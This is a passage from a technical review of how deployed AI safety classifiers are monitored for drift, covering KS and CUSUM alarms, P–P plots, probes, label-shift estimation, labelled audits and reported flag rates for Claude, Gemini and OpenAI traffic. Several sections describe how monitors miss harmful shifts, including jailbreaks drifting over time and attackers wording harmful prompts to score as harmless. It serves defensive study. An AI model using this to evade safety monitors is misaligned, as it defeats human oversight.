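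The exact limits are less certain than the ranking. Leong drew the changed scores from an artificial distribution, tested only 20 changed streams at each share, and started every detector at the moment of the change. The false-alarm rates also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. In another test with real DeBERTa scores and a gradual start, the KS monitor detected a 15% share in 33% to 57% of streams and a 20% share in 67% to 87%, depending only on how the alarm level was set. A limit of about 20% is therefore a fair summary for DeBERTa and windows of this size, but the KS test's limit can differ for other classifiers and window sizes.

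Slow changes delay the alarm further. With a reference sample of 100 scores, the KS monitor took 94 items on average to raise an alarm when changed prompts replaced harmless ones over 50 items. When the replacement took 200 items, the delay was 210 items, and the monitor missed one stream in ten.

### Harmless traffic from several sources

The harmless prompts in these tests all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix. Real users ask for code, stories and advice, and a classifier may give each kind of request slightly different scores even when all are harmless. Leong tested this effect on only one classifier, DeBERTa, using 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources: WildGuardMix, general conversations with an assistant, coding requests, creative writing and longer dialogues.

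On this mixed traffic, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong reset the alarm level using a representative sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%. The KS statistic had correctly detected a difference between two sets of scores, but the difference was unrelated to harm. Raising the alarm level also makes the monitor less sensitive to harmful changes.

Creative writing caused most of the problems. DeBERTa gave 62% of the creative prompts a score above 0.5. Leong removed every prompt that scored above 0.5 before building the streams, but the remaining creative prompts still had a distinctive pattern of scores. Live traffic would include prompts like those Leong removed. It might also have a very different mix of prompts, since only 74 of the 3,768 prompts were requests for code.

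A P–P plot of the same scores would have the same problem. If Monday's traffic contains more fiction than Sunday's, the curve may leave the diagonal, but it won't show that fiction is the cause. Plotting several ordinary weeks against each other would show how much the curve normally moves.

It is unclear how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic. In one of Leong's runs, its false-alarm rate rose to 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. The first result is easy to understand, because a running sum that can detect a small harmful change can also detect a small, constant, harmless mismatch between the calibration sample and normal traffic. CUSUM's success at a 4% share is therefore not yet a good reason to rely on it in deployment.

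### Ten harm categories in recorded traffic

Sandoval and Topcu (August 2026) tested alarms on changes that build up slowly. They assembled a stream of prompts and responses from WildGuardMix and scored it with Llama Guard 3. After 2,000 ordinary items, they began mixing in items from one category of harm, such as fraud, defamation or violence. The share of these items rose steadily from 0 to 0.30 over the next 19,000 items. They did this for ten categories, with ten random seeds each.

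They compared score-KS, a KS alarm on the classifier's scores, with their own monitor. Their monitor uses probes, which are small models that use the classifier's internal representation of an item to estimate the chance that its verdict on that item is correct. They trained the probes on labelled examples that excluded all ten categories. The monitor counts how often the estimate is below 50% and how often it is below 95%, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and applies a form of CUSUM to each of the four counts.

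| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median injected share at the alarm | Alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-KS | 100 of 100 | 0.134 | 0 of 90 |
| Estimated errors | 100 of 100 | 0.115 | 14 of 90 |

If the share of injected items rises steadily, it reaches 0.134 about 8,500 items into the campaign, after about 570 injected items have gone through. It reaches 0.115 after about 7,300 items, of which about 420 are injected. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor would therefore have let through roughly 150 fewer injected items in a typical campaign, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

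The other monitor's earlier alarms don't show that it is more sensitive than score-KS. Sandoval and Topcu set both monitors to allow false alarms in up to 30% of runs, but score-KS raised none in 90 runs on ordinary traffic. A lower alarm level would have made score-KS raise alarms earlier, perhaps early enough to close the gap. The 90 runs were also reorderings of one stream, not independent samples, and even 90 independent runs without an alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

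A third method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), tracks the share of items on which the classifier is unsure. That share was 6.1% in the calibration sample and 7.3% in the ordinary traffic that followed. When Sandoval and Topcu fed these uncertain items into a running sum, this harmless difference was enough to cause a false alarm in all 90 runs.

Unlike Leong's changes, all ten campaigns made the classifier miss more harmful items than it wrongly blocked harmless ones. But score-KS doesn't measure errors, so its alarm looks the same whether the classifier catches the new items or misses them. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor is more informative, because its first alarm came from the "safe" verdicts in all 100 runs. They also built two streams from items that the classifier wrongly blocked, and in those the first alarm always came from the "unsafe" verdicts, at a median share of 0.057.

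The injected shares are large. A share of 0.134 can move the live CDF by up to 0.134, whereas a rise in harmful traffic from 0.05% to 0.15% can move it by at most 0.001. Neither study suggests that a KS alarm would detect such a rise, and the smallest share that Leong's running sums detected was 40 times as large as that rise.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of campaigns, in which they added each category to the reference traffic after dealing with it. Two of the sequences ended when a new campaign raised no alarm. By then, items from earlier campaigns made up 43% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 54% in the other. The missed categories were material harm and fraud, which had set off the alarm every time in the main test. Updating the reference prevents repeated alarms about a known change, but it can make the next harmful change look normal.

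### Using more than the score

A classifier computes thousands of numbers about a text before it reduces them to a score. This internal representation can change even if the score doesn't. To compare two sets of representations, Leong used a test called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It measures how similar the items are within each set on average, and subtracts how similar they are across the two sets:

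MMD² = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 · (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to 0. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, Leong shuffled the items between the sets 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time.

MMD detected the change in all 120 streams, which covered the four classifiers and three kinds of change. It did so at the first opportunity, when its window of 100 contained only changed items. The KS monitor's windows still contained some harmless items, so the two delays aren't comparable. The test didn't measure how MMD performs when only 4% or 20% of items change. On ordinary traffic, MMD gave one false alarm in 30 windows for each of the two small classifiers, none for ShieldGemma and three for Llama Guard 3.

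Sandoval and Topcu measured more directly how much information the score leaves out. They trained one set of probes on the classifier's internal representation and another on the score alone, then used each to find harmful items that the classifier had passed as safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and responses, the score-only probe recovered 22.4% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed, and the probe on the internal representation recovered 70.3%. The table gives the recovered share for all three classifiers in the study.

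| Classifier | Dataset | Score only | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.224 | 0.703 |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.059 | 0.383 |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.699 | 0.806 |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 0.099 | 0.346 |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 0.031 | 0.291 |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 0.445 | 0.546 |

A score-only probe keeps items in order of their scores, so among items the classifier has called safe, it can do little more than lower the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed harmful items often have confident "safe" scores, like those of harmless items. These items are hard to find with any threshold, and a P–P plot can't separate them from harmless traffic either. Beaver is an exception, since its scores alone recovered most of what its internal state recovered.

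These figures don't measure how well a plot would work, because finding individual items is harder than noticing a change in thousands of them. A shift too small to identify any single harmful item may still be visible in a large sample. The probes also need labelled examples and access to the inside of the classifier, which developers usually don't have when they use someone else's classifier over the internet.

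### Simulated changes and real later comments

In both sets of KS experiments, the researchers decided when the change began, what it consisted of and how fast it grew. They needed this control to measure delays and false alarms, but it prevents the results from showing how often real traffic changes in these ways, or how well a monitor works when several changes overlap, such as a news event during an attack. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that drift in live deployment remains untested. Leong's jailbreak prompts were real, but Leong chose when to insert them, and they weren't necessarily newer than the classifiers' training data.

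We can't say how many alarms would be worth investigating without knowing how common real changes are. Suppose a monitor detects 91.5% of harmful changes and has a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and 1 in 100 monitored periods contains such a change. About 14% of the periods with an alarm would then contain a harmful change. With the 23.4% false-alarm rate from the mixed traffic, the share would be about 4%.

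Another experiment used later text instead of a simulated campaign. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a toxicity classifier on older material from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and applied it to comments from 2017. They tracked several simple quantities, including the average score, the flag rate, the classifier's average uncertainty, and missed harm as a share of all comments, but didn't compute a KS statistic.

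The average score fell by 0.0007 and the flag rate by 0.11 percentage points, while the rate of missed harm rose by 1.23 percentage points. Xin and colleagues had set the score-based monitors to respond to much larger changes, so only the label-based monitors raised an alarm.

These numbers partly describe the P–P plot that Xin and colleagues could have drawn. The change in the flag rate shows that F and G differed by only 0.0011 at the threshold. The change in the average score equals the signed area between the two CDFs on the score scale, so it could be near 0 even with large gaps in opposite directions. But the average uncertainty rose by only 0.0065 bits, whereas it would have risen by about 0.1 bits if 10% of comments had moved from scores near 0 or 1 to scores near 0.5. The curve was therefore probably close to the diagonal, but checking this would require the full set of scores.

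The increase in missed harm doesn't necessarily mean the classifier got worse, because missed harm is measured as a share of all comments and rises when toxic comments become more common, even if recall stays the same. Xin and colleagues had chosen the threshold to give at least 85% recall on the older comments if possible, and recall on the 2017 comments was 84.5%. If recall on the older comments was close to 85%, most of the increase came from a larger share of toxic comments. The 2017 set also wasn't a random sample of that year's comments, because the researchers limited how many toxic and non-toxic comments they took from each year.

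They also tested a much larger change, from comments in the Jigsaw dataset to deliberately difficult hate speech in the DynaHate dataset. The average score rose by 0.141, the flag rate by 0.165 and missed harm by 0.131. This time the change in scores was a clear warning, and recall was only 71%. However, a developer who saw only the higher scores might have concluded that the classifier was catching the new material, when it was missing more harm.

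## Experiments on whether scores reveal a loss of accuracy

Suppose a classifier scores every item either 0.9 or 0.1 and flags those scored 0.9. A developer runs it on 1,000 evaluation items and 1,000 live items, and reviewers then label them all.

| Score | Correct label | Evaluation items | Live items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 450 | 300 |
| 0.9 | harmless | 50 | 200 |
| 0.1 | harmful | 50 | 200 |
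| 0.1 | harmless | 450 | 300 |

The two samples have the same share of harmful items, and in each, 500 items score 0.9 and 500 score 0.1. F and G are therefore equal, the P–P curve is the diagonal, and the KS statistic is 0. But the classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 evaluation items correctly and only 600 of the 1,000 live ones. Its recall falls from 90% to 60%, and its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 40%.

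A policy change could cause this by giving old texts new labels. New texts could also cause it, if attackers find wording that scores 0.1 while harmless users take up a subject that scores 0.9. The example would also work with more than two scores, because the curve doesn't depend on labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but random errors corrupt some of the labels. A previously perfect classifier is then wrong at the same rate on every kind of input.

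The curve can also bend while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the live sample instead has 100 harmful items and 900 harmless ones, and the classifier keeps its recall of 90% and its false-positive rate of 10%. It gives a score of 0.9 to 90 harmful items and 90 harmless ones, together 18% of the sample. The curve passes through (0.5, 0.82), which is 0.32 above the diagonal, but the classifier still classifies 900 of the 1,000 items correctly.

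A plot of unlabelled scores therefore can't show whether accuracy has fallen unless the developer assumes something about how scores relate to labels. Having the full text of every live item doesn't remove this need. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), if the correct labels for given inputs can change freely, labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs don't determine each class's score distribution in the new data.

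### Classifiers built on text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Some safety classifiers are small models that take an embedding as input, and they may stop working when a developer updates the language model that produces the embeddings. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen language models. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 7,000 comments. They then perturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments and ran the unchanged classifier on the perturbed embeddings.

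They tried three kinds of perturbation. The first added independent random noise to every number in an embedding, the second added one fixed vector to all the embeddings, and the third rotated them. After each perturbation, they rescaled each embedding to length 1.

Without any perturbation, the area under the ROC curve for toxic against non-toxic comments was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% when the size of the perturbation, σ, was below 0.01. At σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing. Accuracy collapsed to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. (Confidence here is the higher of the score and 1 minus the score.)

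Many of the wrong verdicts were confident. The paper reports 56% accuracy where the classifier reported 90% confidence, and 36% for high-confidence verdicts under the largest perturbation. The classifier was wrong with confidence above 0.8 on 38.4% of all test comments. Overall accuracy was 51.7%, so these were about 80% of the errors, although the paper gives 72%. Sahoo and colleagues explain that noise can flip a raw value from strongly positive to strongly negative without bringing it closer to 0, so the verdict changes but the confidence stays high.

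The random noise was larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes σ = 0.02 as about 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°, but this is true only of the fixed vector. Random noise accumulates over the 896 numbers in an embedding to a length of about 0.02 · √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31°. The result for the fixed vector is puzzling, because adding the same vector to every embedding should move all the raw values by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact. But the paper reports that the area under the ROC curve fell to about 0.5 in this case too. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the changes that real model updates cause as an open question.

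### What the P–P plot would have looked like

Sahoo and colleagues report mean confidence and calibration curves, but not the distribution of scores. Mean confidence doesn't determine the P–P curve. If every score of 0.1 became 0.9, mean confidence would stay the same, but the P–P curve would shift a lot.

Still, the fall in mean confidence shows that the curve left the diagonal. Confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so for its mean to fall by 0.12, the CDFs of confidence before and after must differ by at least 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 at some value c. The share of items with confidence at or below c is the share of scores between 1 − c and c, which is the difference between the heights of the score CDF at those two points. For that difference to change by at least 0.24, at least one of the heights must change by 0.12 or more, so the KS statistic was at least 0.12.

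With 2,000 independent scores on each side, the chance band extends only 0.043 from the diagonal. A P–P plot would have shown clearly that something had changed, but not that the classifier had become useless. The experiment is evidence against relying on average confidence with a loose alarm level, but not against comparing whole distributions.

An easier check in this situation is to rescore the evaluation set, as after any change to the classifier. The old labels still apply, so comparing the new scores with them would reveal the loss of accuracy before any live traffic arrived.

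### When scores do identify a change

Scores are more informative if we can assume label shift, in which the share of harmful items changes but the distributions of harmful items and of harmless items stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that under this assumption the distribution of a classifier's outputs changes if and only if the class shares change. The result also requires that every class in the new data occur in the old data and that the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes.

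With two classes, the second condition means only that recall differs from the false-positive rate. The flag rate then determines the harmful share π, by the same formula as for reweighting the evaluation set, and a developer can work out accuracy as well:

accuracy = π · recall + (1 − π) · (1 − false-positive rate).

For example, take a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If its flag rate rises from 1.59% to 6.9%, the harmful share must have risen from 1% to 10%, and accuracy must have fallen from 98.6% to 95.1%.

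Like reweighting, the calculation fails if recall or the false-positive rate has changed. In the opening example, the flag rate is 50% in both samples. The calculation correctly gives a harmful share of 50%, but it gives a live accuracy of 90% when the true figure is 60%.

Without the assumption, a change in the distribution of a fixed classifier's outputs still means that the inputs have changed, but Lipton and colleagues note that the inputs can also change without affecting that distribution. In their experiments, they removed some examples of one digit from a set of handwritten digit images. When half of that digit's examples were missing, a KS test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a test on the images themselves. Training the classifier further made the KS test more sensitive.

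Later work improved the estimates without removing the assumption. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) adapted detection to data arriving one item at a time. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) identifies two main ways to estimate class shares. One solves for them from known error rates, as above. The other, expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess at the shares, uses it to adjust each item's probabilities, averages these to get a better guess, and repeats. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) notes that the problem has a unique answer only if the class distributions are linearly independent, which for two classes means that they differ.

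### Testing outputs or inputs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether a classifier's outputs were the best thing to compare. They altered two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a class, then tried to detect the changes with different tests. One test compared the raw pixels, and another compared a classifier's ten class probabilities. Both ran a separate KS test on each pixel value or probability and corrected for multiple comparisons. A third test trained a new model to tell old images from new ones. The table gives the share of changes each test detected, averaged over all the kinds of change.

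| What the test used | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Model trained to tell old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The classifier's probabilities worked best at every sample size, even though many of the changes weren't label shift. This supports using scores to detect a change, but a safety classifier usually gives one score, whereas these image classifiers gave ten probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that inputs can change while outputs keep the same distribution. They suspected that such cases were very rare when nobody was trying to cause them, and said that their approach didn't defend against worst-case attacks. Attackers try to cause such cases when they write harmful prompts meant to score like harmless ones.

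Two of their examples show real changes in the data that did not reduce accuracy. In one, the old data were photographs of objects taken from one side, and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. In the other, the tests found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

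Later researchers therefore tried to detect specifically the changes that harm performance. For example, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitor how much different predictive models disagree. They report few false alarms when the data change but performance doesn't suffer.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the classifier's confidence over all live items. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful, so flagging them is right 80% of the time, and the average confidence equals the expected accuracy. In the experiment on embeddings, this method would have detected a decline but missed most of it, estimating 73% accuracy when the true figure was 51.7%.

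Average thresholded confidence raised a false alarm in every ordinary run in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes how the method works. It sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on all the labelled items. The share of live items above the same cut-off is then the estimate of live accuracy. Any method that uses only scores, including this one, must give the same estimate for both samples in the opening example.

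Moreo also proves that estimating accuracy, estimating class shares, and recalibrating the scores are equivalent problems when data change, so a perfect solution to any one of them would solve the other two. A developer who can't estimate the harmful share of live traffic without an assumption therefore shouldn't expect to estimate accuracy without one.

Newer methods train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, above which most items actually have large errors. The method then tracks the share of live items above the cut-off and raises an alarm if that share increases by more than chance would explain. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

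Their limit on false alarms holds only if the second model wrongly marks live items as large errors no more often than it did items in the labelled data. Even then, a harmful change may not raise an alarm, because the tracked share won't rise if the second model rates a new kind of attack as easy to classify.

Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial changes to four tables of data, including house prices and bicycle rentals. It detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then trained models to predict income from census data in one US state and applied them to other states and later years. There the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 2% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 1% of the harmful changes.

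*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each prediction is correct from twelve features of the model's output, including its highest probability and how evenly probability is spread over the classes. It averages these chances over a labelled test set and over the new data, then compares the averages. The null hypothesis is that the model has become worse by more than a chosen margin, whereas in a KS test it is that the two distributions are equal. The filter declares the model suitable only if there is strong evidence against this hypothesis, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". This is a sensible default for safety because a shortage of data can't be mistaken for evidence that the model is suitable.

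The filter worked well on satellite images. It never declared the model suitable in the about 8,400 experiments where the model's accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the new data. On toxic comments, 93.3% of the filter's decisions were right, but those comments came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result provides little evidence about how the filter would handle a change in traffic. For a classifier with two classes, most of the twelve features are also just functions of its single score.

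Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift, in which inputs change but their correct labels don't. They say it doesn't cover label shift and that deliberate manipulation could make it give wrong results. They also show that there is no guaranteed limit on its wrong "suitable" decisions unless its estimates are well calibrated on the new data, which nobody can check without labels. The same problem affects the error rates that Sandoval and Topcu estimate from a safety classifier's internal state. Those estimates are valid when the probes used to produce them are calibrated to current traffic.

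*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels instead. Its main test measures how unusual each new pair of input and label is compared with earlier pairs, and a companion test uses only the inputs. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in the correct labels for given inputs. Neither the companion test nor a P–P plot can detect that kind of change.

On three tabular datasets, the main test took between about 115 and 190 items on average to detect such a change. A method that tracked prediction errors directly, with similar protection against false alarms, took between 475 and 813. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing condition to the theorem behind their limit on false alarms, but the correction didn't affect these experiments. However, the test needs a label for every item soon after it arrives, and live safety traffic rarely has one.

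### What 300 labels add

A labelled audit doesn't require any assumption about how traffic has changed. Reviewers label a random sample of live items and count how many verdicts were right. If the share is p in a sample of n independent items, an approximate 95% confidence interval for accuracy is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose reviewers label 300 live items from the opening example and find that 180 verdicts were right. Estimated live accuracy is then 60%, with an interval from 54.5% to 65.5%. This is clearly below the 90% accuracy on the evaluation set, a drop that unlabelled scores could not have shown, however many were collected.

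Detecting a smaller decline takes more labels. If 261 of the 300 verdicts were right, the estimate would be 87% and the interval would run from 83.2% to 90.8%, which still includes 90%. Reviewers would have to label about 3,460 items to reduce the margin to one percentage point when accuracy is near 90%. The margin depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the volume of traffic, so a large service needs about as many labels as a small one.

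An audit can also correct a label-free estimate. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the estimate's error on a small labelled sample of new data, then adjusting the filter's margin by that amount. If the filter estimated 90% accuracy and the audit measured 60%, the margin would be adjusted by 30 percentage points from then on. They left this correction out of their main experiments because representative labels may be hard to get.

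Labels from other datasets are a poor substitute. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared ways to detect errors that two models share. In one comparison, a detector trained on labels from related datasets had an area under the ROC curve of 0.657, while a confidence measure that needed no labels reached 0.773.

A random audit of this size is of little use for measuring recall because harm is rare. Auditing flagged and passed items separately helps, but can still leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of traffic and 80% of its flags are correct, so the harm it catches makes up 0.4% of traffic. Reviewers label 300 random passed items and find no harm. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share of passed items is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Missed harm could therefore be more than twice as common as caught harm, and recall could be as low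 as 29%. To establish that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to label about 6,700 passed items and find no harm.

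## What observation of real traffic shows

Several groups have compared a safety classifier's behavior on test data and on real conversations. Nearly all published error rates or flag rates, not score distributions. The flag rates on the evaluation set and on live traffic at the same threshold give a single point on the P–P curve.

### From social media to chatbots

Early safety classifiers learned mostly from social media posts and other public text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's moderation system and reported that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's production traffic. They thought this was partly because production texts were usually much longer. Harm was also rare, with 0.04% of sampled prompts involving self-harm and 0.017% containing hateful threats.

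In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch on prompts people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts. Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, caught 2.7% at its recommended threshold of 0.7.

The scores were still informative. In a trial sample, only one of 48 toxic prompts had a Perspective score below about 0.04, compared with about 61% of all prompts in the first round of collection. These figures suggest that roughly 95% of toxic prompts scored between 0.04 and 0.7, higher than most prompts but too low for Perspective to flag.

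Developers now have large collections of real chatbot conversations to test on, so this mismatch is easier to avoid. But those collections go out of date and under-represent long prompts and agents that use tools.

### A fixed detector over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed one detector of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from February to December 2023. The detector was a small language model, which they fine-tuned on the first month of data and ran unchanged on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

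The traffic was only partly real. The 19,650 harmless prompts came from WildChat, but only 54 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks did. About 900 came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues drew the other 3,000 at random, ten a day, from 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They favoured jailbreaks that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added harmful requests from other datasets. The experiment therefore reflects real changes in which jailbreaks were popular, but not how often people used them on any chatbot.

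Piet and colleagues also plotted each day's lowest jailbreak score and highest harmless-prompt score over time, averaged over 28 days. The detector's confidence about jailbreaks fell slowly. A P–P plot can't be reconstructed from these values, because they leave out all the other scores.

We can still estimate how far the extra misses would have moved the curve. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset. If that share stayed constant, a 5.3-percentage-point rise in the miss rate would move the curve by about 0.009 at the threshold. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same rise would move it by about 0.00005.

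Because the drift was slow, Piet and colleagues could retrain the detector each week using its own verdicts as labels. It then caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. But this method needed enough human labels at the start. With human labels for only the first week, the retrained detector caught 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Weekly retraining would also mean rescoring the evaluation set every week.

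### Flag rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic has published flag rates for several generations of classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and an improved version about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The developers had chosen this version's thresholds to add at most 0.5 points of refusals on WildChat's longer conversations, and the live figure was within that limit.

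Cunningham and colleagues tuned two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073%, while the newer one, an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply together with the prompt, refused 0.038%. The older system's refusal rate in deployment was therefore almost twice the newer one's, even though the two rates matched on WildChat. This comparison assumes that both systems ran on similar traffic.

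WildChat is also getting old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes it as one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. If Anthropic scored the recorded replies, some of the difference between WildChat and production may come from differences in the models rather than the users.

The final system's rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial run of the classifier on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure came from a classifier with a different policy. The older design's 0.073% is a fairer comparison and makes the improvement look much smaller.

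A low flag rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. To find out which, Anthropic paid people to attack the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate of any of the systems. This is good evidence about the attacks people tried, but it doesn't measure recall on live traffic.

### A P–P plot calculated from two flag rates

The exchange classifier's two flag rates determine one point on a P–P plot of WildChat against production traffic. The calculation below uses those rates, not a plot published by Anthropic, and treats the highest score during an exchange as that exchange's score.

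The classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, so F is 0.999 just below the threshold. It flags 0.038% of production traffic, so G is 0.99962. The curve therefore passes through (0.999, 0.99962), which is 0.00062 above the diagonal.

Everything the classifier flags lies in the rectangle between this point and the top-right corner. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide and high, the rectangle is one pixel wide and less than half a pixel high. The average slope inside it is 0.38, meaning that flagged scores are 0.38 times as common in production as in WildChat, a difference nobody could see on an ordinary plot. On logarithmic axes showing the shares above each score, the point would be at (0.001, 0.00038), clearly off the diagonal.

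The rest of the curve must rise from (0, 0) to the known point without falling, but it could otherwise have almost any shape. The largest gap could be as small as 0.00062 or greater than 0.999. Production scores below the threshold could be almost identical to WildChat's, or nearly all of them could be lower.

If the largest gap were 0.00062, a KS test would need about 9.6 million scores on each side to bring its 5% critical value down to that size. WildChat has only a million conversations, so the critical value would stay above 0.001 however much production traffic Anthropic collected. Comparing the two flag rates directly would take about 28,000 conversations on each side for 80% power.

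A loss of recall would also be invisible on the plot. If one in ten live flags were a real attack and the classifier began to miss all of those attacks, the point would rise by 0.000038, or about 0.04 pixels.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how a change in harmless traffic can give the wrong impression of a classifier's errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on live Gemini traffic.

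They used real user traffic as a source of harmless prompts. To make the test realistic, they trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also made very long prompts by placing real coding questions or harmful requests inside whole codebases. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table compares three probes trained only on shorter prompts.

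| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Selected for further tests | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, which can dilute a short harmful request. The MultiMax probe uses the strongest signals anywhere in the prompt, and a very long harmless prompt has many places where a strong signal can occur. The selected probe averages over short stretches and takes the highest average.

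If a developer compared short harmless prompts with long ones on a P–P plot, the gap at the threshold would be 0.81 for the MultiMax probe and 0.003 for the attention probe, based on the published rates. The plot would therefore look much worse at the threshold for the MultiMax probe, even though it still caught every long attack and the attention probe missed 88% of them. The attention probe's curve might bend at lower scores, but error rates can't show whether it does.

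Kramár and colleagues also fixed the attention probe by training it on long prompts, which reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much.

### OpenAI's test sets and production traffic

Even an evaluation set made from production conversations can differ greatly from production traffic. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, a set of deliberately difficult conversations, after its models had become almost perfect on an older test set. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives results for this set and for a representative sample of traffic. On the difficult set, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies in the harassment category broke the rules. On representative traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of replies would potentially break its harassment policy, a rate about 320 times lower.

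These rates describe the model's replies as judged by automated graders, not the graders' errors. But if the same grader and threshold produced both rates, a P–P plot of its scores would have a gap of at least 0.177.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests a more representative kind of evaluation set. The researchers took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult conversations, which is about chance.

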